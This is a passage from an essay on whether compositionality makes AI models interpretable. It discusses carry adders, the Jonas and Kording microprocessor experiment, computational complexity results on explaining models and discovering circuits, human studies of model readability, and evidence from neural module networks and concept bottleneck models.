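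Printing out the network's trained weights would not help her. She would be in the same position as the loan officer with the 1,024 weights, but with many more weights.

The same argument applies to safety checks. An inspector could watch every logic gate in a computer running a malicious program and find that each gate works correctly. Some proposals for overseeing AI nevertheless rely on checking small pieces. One would hire thousands of researchers to each interpret one small circuit of a network, and another would divide a difficult task into steps small enough for a person to check. Smaller pieces are easier to understand, but there are more of them, so more of the work is in combining the results.

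Defenders of these proposals generally accept the argument, but reply that people can choose to build understandable systems out of understandable pieces. They say people already do so in chip factories with billions of components, in the tens of millions of lines of code in the Linux kernel and in military operations with millions of people. If so, the remaining work is mostly engineering, and the greater danger is that equally powerful systems that nobody understands will be easier to build. Sceptics doubt that anyone understands even these examples well enough to give solid guarantees about them. An organisation can keep a huge system running when each member knows only a small area and none could say what the system will never do.

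Defenders also point to interfaces, the places where parts exchange information. If the interfaces are simple, a person who studies one part can ignore what happens inside the others. For example, once engineers can build a reliable gate, they can design a processor by thinking about gates instead of transistors. In proposals that divide a task among many people or language models, the interface is natural language. Optimists think it is good enough, but pessimists answer that clients often fail to explain to a seller what they want, even when both agree about the meaning of every word.

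These replies are reasonable, but they support premise 4 only for certain arrangements of parts, so it matters what those arrangements have in common.

### Adding with a carry

Computers can add binary numbers as children add decimal ones, from right to left with a carry. Each position has its own unit, which receives a digit of each number, a and b, and the carry from the position to its right. It outputs one digit of the sum and a carry for the position to its left. All these values are 0 or 1, and every unit satisfies

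a + b + carry-in = sum + 2 × carry-out

A unit has only eight possible inputs, so one can check the equation by hand. If all three inputs are 1, for example, they add up to 3, and the unit outputs 1 as the sum and 1 as the carry. This is how four units add 6 (0110) and 7 (0111):

| Position from the right | a | b | Carry-in | Sum | Carry-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
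| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the sum column gives 1101, which is 13.

To prove that such a chain always adds correctly, let A and B be the numbers formed by the last k digits of the two inputs. Let S be the number formed by the k digits of the sum so far, and c the carry out of the kth unit. Suppose that these k units add correctly, so that A + B = S + 2^k × c. For k = 1, this is just the equation for a single unit with no carry-in. The next unit receives a, b and c, and outputs the digit s and the carry d. Its inputs a and b are worth 2^k times as much as digits in the first position, so

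(A + 2^k × a) + (B + 2^k × b) = S + 2^k × (a + b + c)

= S + 2^k × (s + 2d)

= (S + 2^k × s) + 2^(k+1) × d

The last line is the original claim for k + 1 units, so the claim holds for chains of any length. There are more than 10^38 pairs of 64-digit binary numbers, and someone who has checked eight cases and followed this proof knows that the circuit adds all of them correctly.

Premise 4 holds here because what is true of one unit is also true, in the same form, of the whole chain. Knowing the gates inside a unit would not have been enough to find the proof, because the proof uses an equation about numbers. Finding it requires realising that the ones and zeros are digits and that one of the wires is a carry.

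Now suppose a program redesigns the circuit for speed. A carry may have to pass through every unit in turn, which takes time, so the program merges the gates until each output depends on the inputs through only a few steps. Let the circuit add two-digit numbers, with digits w and x in the first number and y and z in the second. The second digit of the sum from the right is then 1 if the inputs match any row of this table:

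| w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | any |
| 1 | any | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | any |
| 0 | any | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has a gate that checks it, and another gate outputs 1 if any of the checks succeeds. In the old circuit, a wire carried a 1 to the second unit whenever x and z were both 1. The new circuit has no such wire. The gates for the last two rows check x and z, but they check w and y at the same time. The other digits of the sum need five more gates of this kind, and none of them outputs the carry either.

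The two circuits compute the same function, and both are compositional and consist of gates that anyone can learn in a few minutes. A person can still trace any particular sum through the merged circuit, and with two digits can check all 16 inputs. But with eight digits, a circuit built this way needs 636 rows for the eighth digit of the sum alone. A computer could quickly confirm that all 65,536 pairs of inputs give the right answer, but a person looking at the gates would still not see why.

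She could get the proof back by defining the carry herself and showing that the rows agree with it, but she would need to use her own knowledge of addition. If nobody had told her that the circuit adds, she wouldn't know what to define. Even checking whether two circuits always agree is computationally hard in the worst case.

This example is extreme, since designers of fast adders usually calculate several carries at once instead of removing them. But when a neural network learns to add, no designer makes it keep the carry, and Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to use two parallel paths instead.

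### Three video games and 3,510 transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the standard methods of neuroscience to study a much larger circuit whose parts are all known. The circuit was the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers already know how the chip works, so it would be obvious whether the methods had found the right answer.

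An earlier version of the idea appears in Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She finds that all those with no picture on the screen have a damaged video card, and makes similar discoveries about the hard disks and USB ports. The scientists end up with a map of which regions are necessary for which functions, and Brown asks whether they have understood how the computer works.

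Jonas and Kording ran the experiment on a simulated chip. To make the simulation possible, another team had dissolved a real chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and reconstructed 3,510 transistors and their connections. The simulation was accurate enough to start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and Jonas and Kording treated these three games as the chip's behaviour. They could record the state of every transistor at every moment, which nobody can do with the neurons of a human brain.

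They then damaged the transistors one at a time by fixing each in the "on" state, and checked whether each game still drew its first image:

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as those in an adder, that have nothing to do with any particular game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to find Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors in the chip, as the second row might suggest. The chain of adding units shows how such a result can arise. Suppose damage fixes the carry out of the second unit at 1. The circuit still adds 6 and 7 correctly, because that carry was 1 anyway, but 1 + 2 now gives 7. A researcher who tested only these two sums might wrongly conclude that the wire is specific to adding 1 and 2.

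The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. Groups of neighbouring transistors produced rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although they are all physically the same type. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that summarised all the activity in six components picked up the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but Jonas and Kording did not think they learned much from either about how the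 chip processes information.

So complete knowledge of the parts and connections was enough to run the chip, but it did not produce an explanation of how the chip works. This counts against premise 4 if the premise means that knowing the parts and their arrangement is enough for understanding. Students of electrical engineering do learn how the chip works, so it is not beyond human understanding. They learn that it fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that adds them using a chain of one-bit adders like the one above. Jonas and Kording remark that if they had known the chip had adders, they could have looked for them.

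They also admit that they tested only three games, and only the first few seconds of each, and that damaging transistors would have revealed more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was carrying out. When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists objected that it attacked a straw man. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, they rewire themselves as they learn, and they have no software separate from the hardware, so methods that fail on a chip might work on a brain. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, was more sympathetic. He told Science News that researchers can link functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

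Sejnowski's objection is a good one against conclusions about the brain, but it doesn't affect the result about the chip. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) draw the more general lesson that one can describe a system, and even know how to change it, without understanding it. They follow the vision scientist David Marr, who thought that one should first ask what problem a system solves, then what procedure it uses, and only then how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, and Krakauer and colleagues add that bats fly without feathers.

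*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the result to AI, arguing that common interpretability methods such as probing and activation patching repeat the neuroscientists' mistake. Probing trains a simple classifier to read information from a network's activations, and activation patching replaces activations with those from another run. The comparison is fair when researchers use these methods without a hypothesis about what procedure the network follows. It is less fair to interchange interventions, because testing for a proposed algorithm is much closer to looking for an adder than to breaking transistors at random. But someone still has to propose the right algorithm, and knowing the network's wiring may not help much with that.

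### When parts can be studied separately

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes systems whose parts people can study one at a time. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Over short periods, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Over longer periods, the others affect it, but only through their overall state.

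Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose the two cubicles in one room are at 24 and 16 degrees, and the two in the next room are at 12 and 8. If all four are the same size, the first room soon settles at about 20 degrees and the second at about 10. Much later, both approach 15. One can predict the fast change in either room without knowing anything about the other, and the slow change from only the average temperature of each room.

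The adding units are not nearly decomposable in this sense, because they can affect each other strongly. Adding 1 to 0111 gives 1000, so a carry from the rightmost digit changes every digit to its left. But everything to the right of a unit affects it only through the carry, which is a single digit, so the proof could proceed one unit at a time. In the merged eight-digit circuit, the gates for the eighth digit of the sum depend on all 16 input digits, and no single value summarises the first seven positions. Parts are therefore easier to study separately if they interact weakly, as the rooms do, or strongly but simply, as the units in the chain do.

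A wiring diagram doesn't determine how much information passes between boxes or how strongly one box affects the next. A wire may carry one digit or 512 numbers, and the strength of the effect depends on the functions inside the boxes. Even completely separate parts can be hard to understand. In the rebuilt loan model, the two learned tests don't interact until the third box combines their answers, but both are opaque.

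### Parts that change with their surroundings

The philosopher Charles Travis described a case in which a familiar part seems to contribute different things to the same whole. Someone has painted a brown maple leaf green. When a person sorting leaves for decoration points at it and says, "This leaf is green", the sentence seems true. When a person trying to identify the species says the same thing about the same leaf, it seems false, although the words and grammar have not changed.

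Semanticists can respond in several ways. They can say that the second statement is misleading rather than false. They can say that "green" means different things in the two situations, and that its meaning includes a rule for choosing between them. Or they can say that the words fix only part of what the speaker claims and the hearer fills in the rest. The last two responses preserve compositionality, but they require the hearer to know the situation as well as what the words mean.

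Interpretations of a model can face the same problem. Suppose an analyst at the bank studies only employees and discovers that one of the 512 numbers tracks their monthly income. For students, the same number tracks how much money their parents send them. The learned function treats the number the same way in both cases, so the model is no less compositional. But an explanation that calls the number "income" everywhere will be wrong about students. The analyst could use two names and state when each applies, or she could choose a vaguer name, such as "money received each month", and specify the source of the money elsewhere in the explanation. Either way, she first has to study the number in more than one setting.

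Knowledge of the parts may also be of a kind that doesn't combine into knowledge of the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of green fish. Green things and fish are both common, but green fish are fairly rare, so someone who knows what is normal for green things and for fish still doesn't know what is normal for green fish. Researchers often describe a unit in a neural network by the inputs that activate it most strongly, which is also knowledge of typical cases. After describing two units this way, they may still be unable to predict what the network will do with an input that activates both.

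## Size and computational complexity

Someone who understands every part of a model still has to work out what the parts do together. People can combine the words of a ten-word sentence in a moment, but doing the same with the parts of some models would take longer than anyone has. Whether premise 4 holds therefore depends on how much work it takes to answer a question about the whole from knowledge of the parts.

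### Fixed, computable and affordable

Premise 1 requires only that the parts and their arrangement determine what the whole does. A stronger claim is that some procedure computes what the whole does from the parts in a finite number of steps. Premise 4 requires the still stronger claim that a person can carry out such a procedure with the time and memory they have.

Semanticists have noticed the same gap. In a handbook chapter on compositionality, Peter Pagin and Dag Westerståhl treat computability as an extra restriction on the operations that combine meanings, and ease of computation as a further one. They also describe a very weak kind of compositionality, in which only a sentence's individual words and its entire structure, taken all at once, determine its meaning. Premise 1 would be true of such a language, but its speakers would have to learn infinitely many sentence structures one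 by one.

In *Interpretational Complexity*, the report on a research project that began in 2011, Pagin asks how many steps a hearer needs to interpret a new expression, relative to its size. The number must be low, because people have limited cognitive resources and yet interpret speech quickly and reliably. For languages with quantifiers such as "every" and "some", Pagin found that the number of steps stays below the square of the expression's size, so an expression of size 20 would take fewer than 400 steps. He also studied semantic rules that are recursive but not compositional, which may use the words themselves as well as their meanings. He found that the number of steps under these rules can grow faster than an exponential function, and 2 to the power of 20 is already over a million.

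The toy language in which b adds one to the number written in the preceding word has rules of this kind, yet it is easy to interpret. So Pagin's result must describe how much computation such rules can require, not how much they all require. He concludes that a language can be interpreted with little computation only if it is compositional. This is a good reason to expect natural languages to be compositional, but premise 4 needs the converse. *Communication and computation*, a Stanford dissertation, also treats it as an open question how computationally demanding compositionality is for an individual speaker.

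### A rule book that approves nobody

Logic circuits are a good test of the converse, because every gate is simple and the gates combine exactly. A small rule book works in the same way. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant satisfies all five of these rules:

1. The applicant must have a job or a guarantor.
2. An applicant with a job must own a home.
3. A homeowner must have a guarantor.
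4. Nobody with a guarantor may own a home.
5. An applicant with a guarantor must have a job.

Each rule takes a few seconds to understand, and any given applicant is easy to check, but it is less obvious that the bank will never approve anyone. Rules 3 and 4 together exclude all homeowners. Rule 2 then excludes everyone with a job, so rule 1 requires the remaining applicants to have a guarantor, but rule 5 requires anyone with a guarantor to have a job. If the bank dropped rule 5, it could approve applicants who have a guarantor but neither a job nor a home.

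With three yes/no facts about each applicant, a person could check all eight combinations. With 40 facts there are 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and checking one per second would take almost 35,000 years. A computer that checks a billion per second would finish in 18 minutes, but with 80 facts it would need 38 million years.

This is the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. There are often shortcuts. If no rule involves more than two facts, as in the example, there is a method that is always fast, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Once rules can involve three facts, no known method is fast in every case.

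A yes answer to circuit satisfiability is easy to check by running a satisfying input through the circuit. Problems whose yes answers can be checked quickly form the class NP. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Most researchers think it does not, but nobody has proved this.

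Neural networks inherit the difficulty. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show how to turn any circuit into a network that computes the same function. They use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs of 0 and 1, the gates become

NOT x = ReLU(1 − x)

AND(x1, …, xn) = ReLU(x1 + … + xn − (n − 1))

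The AND neuron computes 3 − 2 = 1 when its three inputs are all 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when one of them is 0. An OR gate is an AND gate with its inputs and output negated. Converting a formula into a network is fast, so a fast way to tell whether a network ever outputs 1 would also solve satisfiability quickly.

Tracing one output of a circuit takes only one step per gate. It is harder to answer questions about all inputs at once, such as whether the bank will ever approve a student. The loan officer could answer one such question, predicting the decision for every applicant with a recent missed payment, because her rule had only two tests.

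### Four questions about three kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues used this approach to compare types of model that people consider more or less interpretable. For decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer networks, they worked out how hard it is to answer each of four questions about a model's decision. Decision diagrams include decision trees as a special case. A perceptron compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, as each learned test in the rebuilt loan model does.

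| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Are some k or fewer of the input values enough to guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Are these particular input values enough to guarantee it? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

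A coNP-complete problem is as hard as determining whether a circuit never outputs 1, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the inputs that make a circuit output 1. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a machine that could solve satisfiability problems instantly.

The fast entries come from the way these models combine their parts. Suppose a bank gives 4 points for a job, 3 for a home, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for an existing account, and approves anyone with at least 5. A refused applicant with only an account wants to know the fewest changes that would get her approved. Because the points add up, she can start with the largest gain. A job brings her to 5, so one change is enough. In a decision tree, every applicant follows one path, so a computer can start at the bottom and work out, for each question, the fewest changes needed to reach the opposite decision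 from there.

But one entry for decision diagrams, finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision, is NP-complete, and Barceló and colleagues prove that this holds even for ordinary decision trees. The path that an applicant follows through a tree always gives a sufficient reason, but it may not be the shortest. For example, a tree might first check whether the applicant has a job and then, on both branches, whether she has a guarantor. If both branches approve everyone with a guarantor, the guarantor alone is enough, although the path also includes her job. Finding the shortest reason can be very hard in a large tree with many overlapping paths. Decision trees are the standard example of a readable model, but nobody knows a method that answers this simple question quickly for every tree.

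Two facts make the counting result for perceptrons less serious. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in the points system, counting is fast. With other weights, a computer can still quickly approximate the count as closely as the user wants, which is not true of multilayer networks under standard assumptions.

Barceló and colleagues conclude that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks by this measure, which agrees with common opinion. Whether trees are more interpretable than linear models depends on the question asked about the model. Barceló and colleagues don't claim their measure is the right definition of interpretability. It doesn't account for whether the inputs mean anything to the person asking, so the 512 unlabeled numbers in the loan model would not affect the score. The measure is useful here because it tests premise 4 separately from premise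 3.

The rule book suggests that trees can quickly lose their advantage when combined. Each rule is a tiny decision tree, and the bank requires every tree to output yes. With three facts per rule, the general problem is already NP-complete. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines such combinations of models more generally. Explaining them can be intractable even if every member has a small fixed size, but it remains efficient for combinations of just a few decision trees.

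### Searching for a circuit inside a network

People who study trained networks usually want to know which neurons produce a behaviour, not only which inputs matter. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse the search for such neurons in multilayer networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One problem they study is to find at most u neurons that still give the network's output on one particular input when all others are removed. This problem is NP-complete. It becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the neurons have to reproduce the output on every possible input.

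Adolfi and colleagues found similar obstacles for other common methods. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is NP-hard, and it remains NP-hard if the researcher instead fixes the neurons' activations or replaces them with activations from another run. These problems are still hard in shallow networks, and approximate answers are also hard to find, at least under the five kinds of approximation the team considered. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit that computed XOR only because their networks had a handful of neurons.

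Some less ambitious searches are fast. It is easy to find neurons that are active for one given set of inputs and inactive for another, although this doesn't show that the network uses them. One can also quickly find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a set of neurons that reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one known neuron whose removal changes that output. One way is to remove neurons one by one until the output changes, then put the last one back. In a network of 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs, whereas there are about 10^301 possible sets of neurons.

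The resulting circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that don't contribute to the behaviour, and it may fail on any other input. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some disappointing results of a popular automated method, which goes through a network's components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the behaviour. The method is fast, so it probably can't solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. A researcher who tests the circuit on familiar inputs may then believe she has found the mechanism, when the circuit matches the network only on those inputs.

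### Worst cases and ordinary cases

All these results concern worst cases. An NP-complete problem can have many easy instances, and engineers routinely use satisfiability solvers on large practical problems. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some of the circuit searches in the paper into satisfiability problems and use the same solvers, though this doesn't work for circuits that have to match the network on every input. Trained networks might also be much easier to analyse than the ones in the proofs, which are built to encode difficult puzzles.

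This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that people will never understand large networks. It is less helpful to a defender of premise 4, because a guarantee has to cover the worst cases too. It also makes understanding depend on something other than compositionality. If trained networks are easy to analyse, they must have some helpful structure, like the single carry that links the adding units, and someone has to find it.

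Adolfi and colleagues allow that real networks could have structure that makes their circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far suggests they don't. They cite experiments in which different search methods found different circuits, or circuits that did not match the network. This evidence is indirect, because a poor method can also fail on an easy problem.

Considering only realistic inputs does not necessarily make the questions easier. A bank does not need to know how its model would treat a 19-year-old with 40 years of employment, but excluding such cases requires a way to decide which inputs are realistic. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that if a neural network makes this decision, a wide range of questions are as hard as they are for neural networks without the restriction, even if the model being studied is much simpler. A decision tree can therefore lose its computational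 advantage over a neural network.

However, a computation that is fast for a computer can be too slow for a person to do by hand. A language model with eight billion parameters performs roughly eight billion multiplications for each token, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. At ten seconds per multiplication, the loan officer would need about 2,500 years for one token.

### Small parts in every efficient program

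A defender of premise 4 might propose that a model is understandable if its compositional structure has a reasonable number of parts and each part depends on only a few things. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo et al., 2025) defines almost exactly this property. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of smaller functions that each take at most c inputs, where c is a small constant and the number of smaller functions grows no faster than a fixed power of d.

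They prove that every efficiently computable function has this property. The proof relies on turning any fast computation into a circuit of moderate size. A simple computer can perform the computation on a row of memory cells, one step at a time. Recording the row after every step, each below the last, gives a grid. Each cell's contents depend only on the same cell and its two neighbours in the row above, so a small circuit can compute them. If the computation takes few steps, the grid has few cells, and the small circuits together compute the original function.

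The rebuilt loan model shows that this property is easy to satisfy. Each of the model's two tests multiplies 512 numbers by weights, using 512 one-input functions, then sums the products with 511 two-input additions and makes one comparison. With the final box, the whole model consists of 2,049 functions, each with at most two inputs. The original loan rule also breaks down into small functions, and so does any language model that is practical to run. Having such a decomposition therefore can't distinguish readable models from unreadable ones.

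Danhofer and colleagues instead use the theorem to explain why deep networks can represent functions with very many inputs. To approximate a function of d inputs to within an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer may need a number of parameters proportional to ε⁻ᵈ. A deep network whose layers follow the function's own structure needs a number proportional to d × ε⁻². With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the first network would need ten billion parameters and the second one thousand.

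Danhofer and colleagues add that a function can have a compositional structure and still be impossible to learn from examples. One-way functions, which modern cryptography depends on, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, some families of small circuits can't be learned quickly from their inputs and outputs. So someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs may be unable to predict its behavior, however small its parts are. Access to the intermediate results can make learning much easier, and Danhofer and colleagues suggest that this is why writing out their reasoning in steps helps language models.

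The theorem also does not determine which parts a network uses. Danhofer and colleagues note that one function can have many sparse decompositions, and they list which of these a network learns, and why, as an unsolved problem. The existence of a sparse decomposition alone therefore does not support premise 2.

Requiring a short description isn't enough either. The five loan rules fit into a few lines, but finding their main consequence takes some reasoning, and in larger rule books the gap between the length of the rules and the work of reasoning from them can be enormous. Such a description would still count as parsimonious under the criterion of Gauderis and colleagues, because description length doesn't measure that work.

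### A readable system with ten thousand rules

Researchers disagree about whether size should count against interpretability. Lipton's standard of simulatability excludes large models even if every part is clear. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that most people in the field add a similar condition, but they leave it out of their definition and treat size as a matter of sparsity and simplicity instead. If every rule in a "huge" system has a concrete meaning, they consider its interpretability "just as manifest and inherent as with a small model". At worst, someone may need a software tool to inspect the rules and trace decisions.

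This disagreement is partly about words. Tull and colleagues use "interpretable" for models whose parts have meanings, which is premise 3, while Lipton's simulatability concerns the whole model. These uses are compatible, but premise 4 concerns whether a person with a tool can get answers about the whole model, which depends on how the rules combine.

If a bank uses a balanced decision tree with 10,000 outcomes, each applicant answers at most 14 questions, and a tool can display the ones that led to a refusal. The tool can also quickly check whether the tree ever approves anyone under 21 by looking for a path that fits. Tull and colleagues' view is convincing for a model like this. Suppose the bank instead uses a rule book with 10,000 rules that must all hold, each as clear as the questions in the tree. A tool can still show which rules an applicant broke, but it might run for years without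 finding out whether the bank could approve anyone under 21.

Even when a tool succeeds, its user may not learn why the answer is true, as when a computer checks the merged adder. The answer is enough for many purposes, but the user would need to rerun the tool whenever the rules change.

### How size affects readers

Complexity theory describes how effort grows as models get larger, but it can't establish how large a model people can understand. Several experiments have tested this limit directly.

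In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work out by hand the outputs of decision trees, logistic regression models and small neural networks, and also the new output after a small change to the input. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of operations increased, and participants did better with trees and logistic regression than with neural networks. Every operation was simple arithmetic or a comparison, so the results support Lipton's view that the amount of calculation matters.

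*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examines what makes a set of rules hard to use. The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments, using made-up rules about aliens' food and medicines so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict what the rules would recommend, check a given recommendation, or say whether it would change if one fact were different. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often the same facts came up, and whether the rules used new intermediate concepts that participants had to work out first.

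More complex rules mostly made people slower, and the effect on accuracy was less clear. Intermediate concepts slowed people down more than additional length did, and repeating facts made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that dividing a model into more meaningful parts always makes it easier to understand. An intermediate concept, such as the carry in an adder, can make a general proof possible, but it gives someone answering a single question an extra thing to work out. The rules in these experiments were short enough for people to work through, so the results don't show what happens when tracing a decision by hand becomes impractical.

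Being able to trace a model doesn't necessarily help people use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 participants, most of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw a black box. All versions gave the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what participants saw.

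People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, participants who saw the weights were less likely to notice and correct it than those shown a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, since people focused on the weights may have paid less attention to the apartment.

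## Evidence from models designed to be compositional

The rebuilt loan model shows that premises 2 and 3 can fail, but it is an invented example, so it is weak evidence of what happens in practice. Since 2016, researchers have trained several kinds of model whose parts were supposed to mean something. Each design fixes some things in advance and leaves the rest to training, and the parts have often not done what they were named for.

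### Modules with names

In *Neural Module Networks* (2016), Jacob Andreas and colleagues answered questions about images by assembling a new network for every question. For "What color is the tie?", a grammar parser reduces the sentence to color(tie), and fixed rules turn this into a layout of modules:

classify[color](attend[tie])

The attend[tie] module outputs a heat map of the image, which should be bright where the tie is. The classify[color] module takes the heat map and the image and outputs a color. Longer questions get longer layouts. "Is there a red shape above a circle?" becomes

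measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))

Here one module finds the circle, another shifts the bright area upwards, a third keeps only what is also red, and the last outputs yes or no.

The architecture fixes the types of module, the kind of data each passes on, and the layout for each question. Training determines what the modules compute, based only on whether the final answer is correct. For example, attend[tie] is never trained on images in which the tie is marked. On a set of artificial questions about colored shapes, the module networks got about 91 percent right, compared with 65 percent for a standard network. The layouts also looked like explanations, since anyone could read the steps.

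In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Sanjay Subramanian and colleagues checked whether the modules performed those steps. In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence about two photographs was true. For a sentence about black dogs, find[dogs] should select the regions of the photographs that contain dogs, filter[black] should keep the black ones, and a counting module should count them. People marked the regions that each module should select. The researchers calculated an F1 score, which is high only if a module selects most of the right regions and few wrong ones. The best possible score was 0.89, because the list of candidate regions was incomplete.

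| Version of the network | Sentences judged correctly | F1 score of the modules |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible learned counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Better fixed counter, isolated words and pretraining | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The first version was almost as accurate as a network without modules, but its modules mostly selected the wrong regions. Its counter was flexible enough to compute much more than a count, so the network could answer correctly even if the earlier modules performed poorly. In the second version, the counter could only add up the probabilities it received, so the answer depended more on the earlier modules.

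The word representations were another problem because they came from a network that had read the whole sentence. The vector for "dogs" therefore carried information about "black", so find[dogs] could already select just the black dogs, leaving nothing for filter[black] to remove. In the third version, each module received only its own words. The researchers also pretrained the modules on images with labelled objects and used a new counter that corrected for overlapping regions.

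All these networks have modules with the same names in the same layouts, so the large differences in F1 must come from what is inside the modules and how training shaped it. Even after the repairs, the modules reached only about half the possible score. In a second task, about paragraphs of text, the researchers trained some modules directly on the intermediate results people expected. This brought the modules' outputs much closer to those results without lowering answer accuracy.

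As in the rebuilt loan model, the names didn't determine what the parts computed, even though the designers chose the names before training and built the system around them.

In ViperGPT (2023), a later system, a language model writes a short program that calls existing models, such as an object detector. These models have already been trained and tested for their jobs, so their names are more trustworthy. But ViperGPT can also call BLIP-2, a model that answers whole questions about images by itself. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023), Apoorv Khandelwal, Ellie Pavlick and Chen Sun found that ViperGPT kept much of its performance when they removed BLIP-2, and also when they kept BLIP-2 and removed the other modules. A user can read the program to see which modules ran, but can't tell from it which ones the system needed.

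### Concepts that carry more than their names

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named in 2020, address the weakness of module networks more directly. One of their models grades arthritis from knee X-rays. Its first stage estimates medical concepts, such as whether there are bone spurs, and its second stage grades the arthritis using only these estimates. Training compares each estimate with the concept's correct value, as judged by a person.

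Premise 3 holds for the concepts because doctors chose them. Premise 2 may not hold, even though the second stage receives only the first stage's output. That output usually consists of probabilities instead of yes/no answers, and a probability can carry additional information in its decimals.

Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). In one experiment with handwritten digits, the only two concepts were "this is a four" and "this is a five". The second stage had to tell odd digits from even ones, but the researchers left fours and fives out of the data. The right answer to both concept questions was therefore always no, so the second stage should have done no better than guessing. It was correct about 70 percent of the time.

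Suppose, for example, that the first stage gives sevens a 3 percent chance of being a four and gives sixes a 0.1 percent chance. Both estimates are good, since neither digit is a four. But a second stage that labels a digit odd whenever this probability is above 1 percent will classify both correctly. Researchers use the term leakage for cases like this, where a concept also carries information that its name doesn't describe, here whether the digit is odd.

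Leakage matters most when someone wants to correct the model. Suppose a doctor sees bone spurs that the model missed and changes the estimate from 0.31 to 1. If the second stage was using the exact value to infer something else about the knee, the correction deletes that information and could make the grade less accurate. Training both stages together increases the risk, because it rewards any concept value that improves the final answer.

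Rounding the concepts to yes or no closes this channel, but the model then loses accuracy if the list of concepts omits something important. Such omissions are often why the leaked information was useful. Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez (2022) therefore gave the missing information a separate channel, so the named concepts no longer had to carry it. This makes the named concepts more reliable, but the information in the separate channel remains unnamed.

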